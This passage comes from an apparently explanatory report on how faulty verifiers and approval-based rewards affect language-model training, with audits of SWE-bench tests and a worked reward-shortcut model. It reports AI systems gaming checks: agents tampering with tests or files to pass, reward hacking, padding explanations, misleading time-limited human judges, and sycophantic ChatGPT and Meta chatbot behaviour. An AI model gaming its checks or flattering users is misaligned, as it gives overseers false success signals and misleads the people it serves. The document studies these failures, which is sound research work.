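A patch that a maintainer would reject may still work. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the issue correctly, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons mean the software malfunctions. The distinction also affects comparisons between models. The share of mergeable patches hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many more of the failures were only about code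 quality instead of failed tests. Poor quality is a defect if the project has to maintain the code for years, but perhaps not if a user needs one bug fixed today. An auditor should therefore report the reasons for rejection separately.

The researchers also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half of what the automatic grader gave them. The grader rarely rejected valid patches. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

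The researchers note that they studied only one benchmark and one way of running the models, that the issues were old, and that the maintainers reviewed patches without the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change. They also note that the models had a single attempt, whereas human developers revise their work after feedback, so the study does not show that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Merge rates seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant among the best models of their time. Results may differ for newer models.

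### Merged patches that do not work as described

Maintainers can also be too lenient. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that AI agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, and three improved speed or memory use by less than claimed. Six made no significant difference, and three made things worse.

Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. One replaced a slow search in a Java library with a faster one that could miss an entry if the entries were added in descending order. Another changed a permission check so that a failed condition on a junior role could block access that a senior role had granted.

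Most of the tests that came with these changes could not show whether the change worked. Qi and colleagues were able to run the tests on the old code in 28 cases, and the tests passed in 17 of them. In a similar case, an agent added a test that required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code already did this in about 0.04 milliseconds, so the test would have passed even if the function had become 2,000 times slower. An auditor can easily check a test by running it on code that has the defect. If the test passes, it can't detect that defect.

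Qi and colleagues chose changes that included a test and were feasible to run, so the 9 failures in 30 are not an estimate of the failure rate for all AI-written speed improvements. Whether a change makes code faster can also depend on the size of the job. The Java search was 9% slower than the old code with the four entries used in the original proposal, but 4.8 times faster with 600.

### Audits of the SWE-bench tests

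Audits of test suites often report a percentage of "flawed" tasks, which can combine false rejections with false acceptances. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular details of the solution, and in 18.8% they checked features that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

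These faults cause false rejections. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model often failed, and false rejections are most common among those. A test suite that readily accepts wrong patches makes a problem look solved, so this selection would tend to leave such problems out. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and can't be used to estimate how many accepted patches are wrong.

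OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%).

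Only one of OpenAI's four main categories, tests with low coverage, covers incomplete fixes that pass. Engineers chose this label most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes is not recorded as a failure.

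In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured false acceptances directly. They ran stricter tests on 11,041 patches that came from the top 30 systems and had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The stricter tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

To make the tests stricter, Yu and colleagues first used a language model to write tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests never ran. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch those that still passed. One task required converting a database password to text before handing it to another program. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also notes that the grader runs only the test files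 that the human developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch that breaks something elsewhere in the project can pass.

The 19.8% estimate of the defective share of accepted outputs assumes that the stricter tests are right. Yu and colleagues checked their tests against the projects' own fixes and loosened those that accepted only one particular solution, but a test can pass the official fix and still reject a different correct one. In Zhang's audit of simpler programs, only about half of the accepted programs that failed extra tests were wrong. If the same were true here, the defective share would be closer to 10%.

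### Searching for wrong outputs that pass

Before any model trains on a verifier, an auditor can also test it by writing deliberately wrong outputs and checking which ones it accepts. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write wrong patches that would pass the existing tests. For SWE-bench Verified, the model had up to three rounds and could learn from its first-round failures. It found a passing patch for 14 of 49 tasks, about 28.5%. In R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for RL, a single attempt per task succeeded on 4 of 16, or 25%. The SWE-bench audit cost $6.04 in model fees.

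These are shares of tasks, so they are not comparable with Yu and colleagues' share of patches. A task counts if even one wrong patch gets through, although ordinary models might never write that patch. Rajan also counted a search as successful when the tests passed the patch, so the result assumes that the model's patch was actually wrong. The samples are also small enough that, through chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and from 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym.

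Rajan looked for signs that the weak tests also raise real scores. Across 134 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, success was about 14 percentage points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35, after adjusting for human ratings of difficulty. The difference went the same way for 123 of the 134 systems, but this agreement is limited evidence because every system attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 weak tasks are easier in a way the ratings missed, nearly every system will do better on them.

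*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, which feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray generated right and wrong answers from templates and ran them through pairs of verifiers, one with known bugs and one stricter. An answer that only the buggy verifier accepts points to a specific fault. For example, one buggy mathematics checker took the first number anywhere in the response as the answer, and it accepted 83% of the wrong responses. Ray planted the bug and chose the mix of answers, so this rate doesn't predict what would happen with a real model.

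Ray also tried existing open-source checkers. One called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers labelled wrong and all 40 labelled right. In all ten cases, the right number appeared in the text but the response didn't mark it as the final answer. These are errors only if the designer requires a marked answer. Another checker, built on the SymPy mathematics library, accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 right ones, but it could read only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for math-verify.

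A low false-acceptance rate can also come from a verifier that doesn't work. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong responses, but only because it couldn't read any of them. An auditor should therefore report how many outputs the verifier could read and how many sound ones it accepted, alongside the false-acceptance rate.

### Choosing between tests, model judges and people

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several ways of checking the same programs. They gave AI coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Five model judges read the finished programs, and people reviewed the suspicious ones.

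Fourteen programs from three commercial agents passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacking, and three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one did not handle an unusual case. An auditor looking for defects would want to find these four as well.

Held-out tests missed other defects, such as shortcuts in three programs by Claude Code that also passed every visible test. Gabor and colleagues drew the held-out tests at random from the original suite, so both sets had the same gaps. An auditor can expect to find more defects by writing new tests than by setting aside some of the old ones.

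The model judges did well at spotting reward hacking. GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 known cases among 308 submissions, both on problems with faulty tests. GPT-3.5, a much older model, missed 6. However, people reviewed only 27 programs in full and spot-checked the rest, so a hack that every automatic method missed would probably not appear in these figures. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which model judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench.

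Rajan found a more basic weakness in a model judge that read test code without running it. The judge had endorsed 24 new tests as able to catch a wrong patch. Rajan ran 8 of them, and 6 failed on the correct solution. One expected a function to do the opposite of what it is meant to do. In a later run, 65 of 105 model-written tests failed on the correct solution. Running each test on a solution known to be correct exposes this fault and takes little effort.

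Gabor and colleagues say held-out tests are typically cheaper than model judges, and suggest using them as a first filter to save on model calls. Tests are also less vulnerable to misleading instructions hidden in an output. Human review is the most expensive. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified used six engineers per problem and needed at least 828 individual reviews, and its audit of SWE-bench Pro needed 1,430. Human reviewers also make mistakes, as the maintainers did if the human-written patches they rejected were sound.

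It is sensible to run the tests on every output, use a model judge on a large sample, and have people review a smaller one. The human sample should include outputs that passed both automatic checks, to find defects that both miss. Even if reviewers examine 200 such outputs and find no defects, the true defective share could be as high as about 1.5%.

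## Predicting what training on a faulty score will do

An audit measures a verifier's errors on one model's outputs at one moment. Training then changes those outputs, so the designer needs to predict whether the errors will slow the model's learning, limit how much it improves, or teach it something harmful. If the errors are random, the designer can largely predict this from the error rates. Otherwise, the designer also needs to know which defective outputs the verifier accepts, how their reward compares with that of sound outputs, and how often the model already produces them.

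### Random errors

Suppose a model gets a task right with probability $p$. From here on, let $a$ be the verifier's false-acceptance rate and $b$ its false-rejection rate. Each accepted answer earns 1 point, so the expected reward is the reported success rate from the previous section in new notation:

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)p.$$

The verifier in that section's worked example accepts 30% of defective outputs and rejects 5% of sound ones, so a model with a true success rate of $p$ has an average score of $0.30 + 0.65p$. A model that is never right still scores 0.30 on average, and each extra point of true success adds only 0.65 points to the score.

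The constant 0.30 has no effect on the direction of training under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The direction depends on the slope, $J = 1-a-b$, which is the difference in average reward between a right answer and a wrong one. Statisticians call it Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that right answers become more likely if $J$ is positive. If $J$ is zero, training has no direction. If it is negative, the verifier gives wrong answers more reward on average, and the model gets worse. They tested this by randomly flipping rewards while training a model with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to write Python. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

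According to this theory, random errors slow learning but don't lower the accuracy the model eventually reaches. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the verifier above gives right answers an average advantage 1.41 higher than wrong ones. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2.04, so learning starts at about 69% of the normal speed.

A real training run has a limited budget, so slower learning can lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report Rad and colleagues' final scores at $J = 0.3$ as 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Some models tolerate much more error. One reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. Another collapsed with 30% flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

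Gupta and Joshi describe an exception, a mathematics model that gained 21.4 points when its rewards were completely random, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. $J$ is zero for random rewards, so the theory predicts no improvement. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why this model improved, but one explanation is that it had already seen the test problems. Whatever the cause, an improved test score doesn't prove that the reward was good.

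### Errors that pay for the same output every time

An average error rate can hide large differences between wrong outputs. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If the tests are erratic, each wrong program might have a 5% chance of passing on each run. It then earns an average reward of 0.05, and training makes it less likely. But the tests might instead always reject 19 out of 20 wrong programs and always accept the twentieth. $J$ is 0.95 in both cases, yet in the second case the twentieth program earns as much reward as a correct one on every attempt. More training can't average this error out, because it always favors the same wrong program. The letter-deleting program benefited from this kind of error.

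A defective shortcut can also earn more than honest work, because honest work sometimes fails. Suppose a model has two ways of attempting a problem:

- The sound method solves 60% of problems. The verifier accepts 95% of the correct solutions and none of the failed ones, so the method earns 0.57 on average.
- The shortcut never solves the problem, but the verifier accepts it 95% of the time, so it earns 0.95.

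Before training, the model uses the shortcut in 5% of its attempts.

Many training runs include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They maximise

$$\text{expected reward} - \beta D,$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence). The number $\beta$ is the price of that movement, in units of reward. As Rad and colleagues show for a problem of this form, the best mixture multiplies each method's starting frequency by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of shortcut attempts to sound ones is

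$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times e^{(0.95-0.57)/0.1} \approx 0.053 \times 44.7 \approx 2.35,$$

which makes the shortcut's share about 70%. At $\beta = 0.2$ the multiplier is only 6.7, and the share is about 26%.

| $\beta$ | Shortcut's share of attempts | Average score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 0.59 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.61 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 0.67 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.84 | 18% |
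| 0.05 | 99% | 0.95 | Under 1% |

The score rises as the model gets worse. Halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier. A large $\beta$ would keep the shortcut rare, but it would also hold back real improvements. Without any penalty, the optimum is to use the shortcut every time, although training may stop long before the model gets there.

The starting frequency matters too. If the model initially uses the shortcut once in a thousand attempts, the shortcut's share at $\beta = 0.1$ is only about 4%.

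An audit before training would have raised little alarm. At the start, this verifier accepts about 11% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of right ones, so $J$ is 0.84 and the theory of random errors predicts nearly normal learning. Once the shortcut makes up 70% of attempts, the same verifier accepts 81% of wrong outputs. $J$ is still positive, at 0.14, but the model has lost more than two-thirds of its real successes. The theory fails here because it assumes that every wrong output is equally likely to be accepted.

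This simplified example keeps the sound method's success rate fixed, though training might improve it. But even a method that solved every problem would score only 0.95, the same as the shortcut. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for pass-or-fail scores, so a given $\beta$ would restrain the model at most about half as strongly as the table suggests.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

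Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic errors in a verifier to see how they would affect training. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% in 500 steps.

False rejections mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, the smaller model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

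False acceptances did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to the right one, the models improved for a while and then stopped improving. By about step 50, nearly every answer earned the reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

In another test, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for the correct verifier. The model could open with "Certainly!" and then do the sum as usual, but to include "python", it learned to write something that looked like code, followed by an invented result.

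Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with many short phrases, recording how often each appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Rewarding a common phrase caused a collapse if the phrase went with wrong answers, but accuracy levelled off if it went with right ones. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers tended to disappear and did no harm. Under the formula above, even a rare shortcut grows if it earns more reward, but these runs sampled only four answers per problem, so the model had few chances to be rewarded for a rare phrase before other behaviours became dominant.

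A verifier with a lower error rate can lead to a worse result. Egashira and colleagues found this when they halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The models apparently learned from the one-sided error to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

These errors were artificial and the task was easy, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar collapses with real verifiers. In one case, a language model judge tended to accept answers that began with a generic opening. A model trained against this judge produced the same stock phrase as its output 94% of the time.

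### A leaky test suite that did little damage

Zhang tested the effect of false acceptances that occur naturally in a real test suite. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison, the number of runs and the margin for an acceptable loss before collecting the data.

Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model in two arms, each with five runs using different random seeds. Every run used the same 250 MBPP problems and lasted 400 steps. The "leaky" arm received rewards based on the original tests, while the "hardened" arm received rewards based on the hundred or so extra tests per problem instead. Neither arm had a penalty for drift. Zhang then used the extra tests to grade both arms on 292 problems not used in training.

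The hardened arm finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead. The 90% interval was −0.42 to +0.74 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound was 0.75, half the 1.5-point margin. If anything, this grading should have favoured the hardened arm, because that arm had trained on the same kind of tests.

Both arms improved over the starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second set. The gap between them was small even though training worked. But a loss of 0.75 points would be at least a quarter of the improvement from training, so the bound is less reassuring than a comparison with the 1.5-point margin suggests.

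The leaky arm's training reward was 8.37 points higher than the hardened arm's, with no matching gain on the held-out problems. Anyone who compared the two by training score would have picked the leaky arm.

Of the 2,821 rewarded programs in the leaky arm that failed the extra tests, 1,342 (47.57%, rounded to 48% earlier) were actually wrong. The true share could plausibly be from 36% to 61%, because the programs cluster in a limited number of problems. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang identified more cases where the extra tests were at fault. This part of the analysis was exploratory. In two other model families, with 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters, the shares were 45% and 63%.

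A check that took little compute predicted, before training, which problems would often produce false rewards. Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and flagged the problems where some solutions passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on flagged problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on unflagged ones. The check did not reliably predict lost ability. On 47 flagged held-out problems, the hardened arm finished 1.60 points ahead in the first model family but 1.39 points behind in the second.

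Zhang also ran the two smaller families for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and found no growth in the share of answer groups whose only accepted programs failed the extra tests. The evidence ruled out a modest rise in one family, but in the other the experiment would have missed a rise of about four percentage points nearly two-thirds of the time.

The formula from the shortcut example suggests why the wrong programs didn't spread. They earned the same reward as correct ones, so the factor $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ is the same for both and their relative frequency doesn't change. Training made accepted programs more common without favoring the wrong ones. Samples from the untrained models support this. On 9 of 11 problems with persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among accepted programs before training as after.

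### A verifier that rewarded padding

In Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues' *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training on a faulty verifier made the model worse. The model had to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features had determined each decision. An explanation's true score was high if it cited those features and few others.

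One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features could never lower its score, so a model could score well by citing nearly every feature.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this verifier for 150 steps and recorded the true score separately. On 96 held-out cases, the proxy score ended at 0.940, but the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. In a second run, the number rose from 5.1 to 8.6 and the true score fell to 0.639.

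Several other verifiers started from the same model and the same true score of 0.731. Two figures in a cell are from two runs.

| What the verifier scored | True score after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The exact features | 0.838, 0.905 | Explanations improved |
| Whether the cited features were sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Whether they included the relevant features, ignoring extra ones | 0.692 | Padding |
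| Only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 | Nearly all answers earned full marks, and 137 of 150 steps taught nothing |
| The exact features, with each one misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | Weakened signal |
| The exact features, under rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| The features that a language model judge found in the text | 0.865 | No clear harm |

The first two rows differ by about 0.22 on average. Nearly two-thirds of that gap is improvement the model missed, and the rest is decline from its starting point. Random misreading did almost as much damage as padding. But a 15% error rate per feature corrupts about 80% of explanations, and 150 steps leave little time to recover from a delay.

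The size of the damage did not replicate. In ten later runs with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency verifier again did worse than the exact one every time, but the difference was only 0.017 to 0.096, and it exceeded two standard errors in seven of the runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller effect, including numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, but none accounted for it.

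The best measure they found for predicting the damage before training was *selection error*, the probability that the verifier ranks the worse of two explanations above the better one. It was about 21% for the sufficiency verifier and 50%, no better than chance, for the one that scored only the decision. Among verifiers with similar selection errors, those that scored too generously did more harm than those that scored too harshly. The ordering held in the later runs, but the numerical relationship did not, so selection error can help a designer compare verifiers but not predict the loss from a particular one.

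### Why the two experiments came out differently

The most important difference is probably the kind of scoring error. A wrong program that passed the leaky tests earned no more than a correct one. In the access-rules task, an explanation with extra features could earn more than a shorter one that had left something out. That score was also graded, so each additional feature could raise it slightly, and the model could move towards padding gradually. The starting model already tended to pad, citing five or six features when typically about three were relevant.

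The length of training can't explain the difference by itself, since the harmful runs were shorter. Model size might matter, because the harmed model had 4 billion parameters and Zhang's had at most 1.5 billion. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' later comparisons, the damage was greater when the starting model was better trained, rising from 0.017 to 0.087 as the initial score rose from 0.672 to 0.764. A more capable model may be better at finding what the score rewards.

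Evidence from larger models also suggests that better verifiers are worth having. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained command-line agents using models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their filter found at least one quality problem in over 60% of the available training tasks. They trained on fewer than 30% of the tasks, and the gains from RL were on average 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another.

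This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false acceptance. The filter also removed tasks with mismatched instructions and tasks that a strong model couldn't solve in two attempts, and Yao and colleagues added a penalty for repetitive behaviour. Any of these changes could have produced part of the improvement, whereas Zhang changed only the tests.

No published experiment has varied error type, model size and training length separately on the same task. The range of models is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

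### Errors that do no harm or even help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that some wrong rewards make little difference. One harmless kind is a wrong reward that is still below the model's average reward at the start of training. If the average is 0.5 and a bad answer earns 0.2 instead of 0, training will usually still make that answer less likely.

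Errors on very rare outputs are also harmless, at least for a time. Shang and colleagues prove that if the true and proxy rewards differ only on outputs that the starting model hardly ever produces, training on either reward gives nearly the same model. But for the guarantee to hold, those outputs must be exponentially rarer the longer training runs.

More surprisingly, underpaying a mediocre answer can help. Consider a model that gives a bad answer 60% of the time, a mediocre one 35% and an excellent one 5%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.225. In Shang and colleagues' simplest case, the initial push towards each answer is its probability multiplied by its reward above the average:

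- Mediocre: $0.35 \times (0.5 - 0.225) \approx 0.096$
- Excellent: $0.05 \times (1 - 0.225) \approx 0.039$

Training therefore favours the mediocre answer at first, and the model can get stuck on it for a long time. If the verifier wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.05. The push towards the mediocre answer becomes slightly negative, about −0.018, and the push towards the excellent one rises to about 0.048.

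If a model is much more likely to produce half-working programs than working ones, giving partial credit for passing some tests, instead of all-or-nothing scoring, can hinder it from learning to write working programs. Shang and colleagues found this effect in experiments as well as in proofs. The proofs assume a simplified model, a single prompt and exact knowledge of the average reward, so they can't be used to predict how large the effect will be in a real run.

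### When a rare shortcut becomes common

A scoring error on a rare output becomes harmful if an earlier stage of training makes that output common. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic puzzle that models solved by editing program files. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files so that the check passed anyway. A separate check of the arithmetic, not used in training, showed which the model had done.

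When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with RL alone, only two learned to tamper. The others improved at the puzzle despite the faulty check. They then took models that had not tampered and, before RL, trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by tampering. The models still almost never tampered when RL began, but in two of them the tampering rate peaked at 80 to 90% during RL. One model with 8 billion parameters stayed near zero, so exposure to the shortcut doesn't always lead a model to adopt it.

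To separate the effect of the share of bad examples from that of the amount of data, Khalifa and colleagues also trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20% involved tampering. With 5%, tampering started later than with the higher shares and, in two of the models, levelled off at a lower rate. A designer who uses the same weak check to select examples and to reward answers therefore exposes the model to the check's loopholes before rewarding it for using them.

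Models that learn to cheat on one task can also cheat on others. Khalifa and colleagues found that the trained models also cheated on ordinary programming problems with some visible and some hidden tests, as judged by a language model. Zhang cites a more serious result from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model that learns to hack its reward can become misaligned more broadly. Zhang points out that ordinary wrong code lacks the cheating behind that result, but did not test whether rewarding such code is less likely to cause broader misalignment.

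## Using people's approval as the reward

When people score outputs, they can reward a defect because they like it or don't notice it. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound may rate praise above a warning. Someone with three minutes to check a long argument may accept one that reads well but is wrong. The flattering or persuasive answer can then score higher than an honest one because of its defect.

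### Answers that became more convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF widens the gap between how correct a model's outputs look and how correct they are. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests. The judges saw outputs from before and after RL without knowing which was which, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

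| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RL | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading: users' general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming: the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

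Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first case, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed.

After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the suite, but its error was easy to find.

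Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The judges spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the others, and most of them judged less accurately, so the result did not come from a few careless people. When they rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often, so the problem was the faulty reward rather than RL itself.

For programming, Wen and colleagues based the reward on automatic tests because their judges mostly checked programs with a few simple inputs. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63), but it was still a stand-in for approval. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now old. The judges had three minutes, which is far too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Judges with more time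 would probably catch more errors, but many chatbot ratings come from people who spend less than three minutes.

### Training on heart reactions

Meta tested approval as a reward on users of its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart emoji. They added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. One version of the chatbot was trained with a weight of 0.1 on the heart score, another with 0.3, and a third without it. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

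| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The two models trained on hearts from users learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Ending a conversation early doesn't make it pleasant, so this is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. In one case, the model answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both models also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

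The helpfulness figures come from another reward model, not from the users in the live test, so they don't prove that users got 16% less help. But the version with the most goodbyes would have ranked first on hearts alone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar change to ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to its GPT-4o model added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

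OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer earns more when

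$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w,$$

which happens once $w$ exceeds one third. Below that weight, approval narrows the honest answer's lead without reversing it. A designer can therefore raise the weight several times without seeing the preferred answer change, then reverse it with one more small increase. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test comparing the responses of a small number of users who had the new version with those of other users. Those with the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI says such tests look at thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. The first two measure much the same thing as the new reward, so they could not serve as a held-out test for flattery.

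Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on their impressions, and it launched because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

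OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later it announced that problems such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and A/B results looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing, an optional early trial for users and clearer notes on known limitations. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reported that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged for independent checks.

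### The version called "HH"

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a somewhat different account in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. They report that OpenAI had several candidates for the April update, and that one of them, "HH", stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at the company.

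The accounts differ most on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. But if Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right, the people who decided on the launch had a more specific warning available than OpenAI's account suggests.

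The two accounts also differ on the cause. OpenAI says several changes may have combined to produce the problem, while the newspaper reports that staff found a single cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI is better placed to know but has an interest in how the public sees the problem, and outsiders can't check either explanation without the training records.

OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that this version, called "GG", was also sycophantic, and cite a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticized "the last couple of" updates for the same fault. A rollback removes only the defects introduced after the restored version. GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

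### What the reported harms can show

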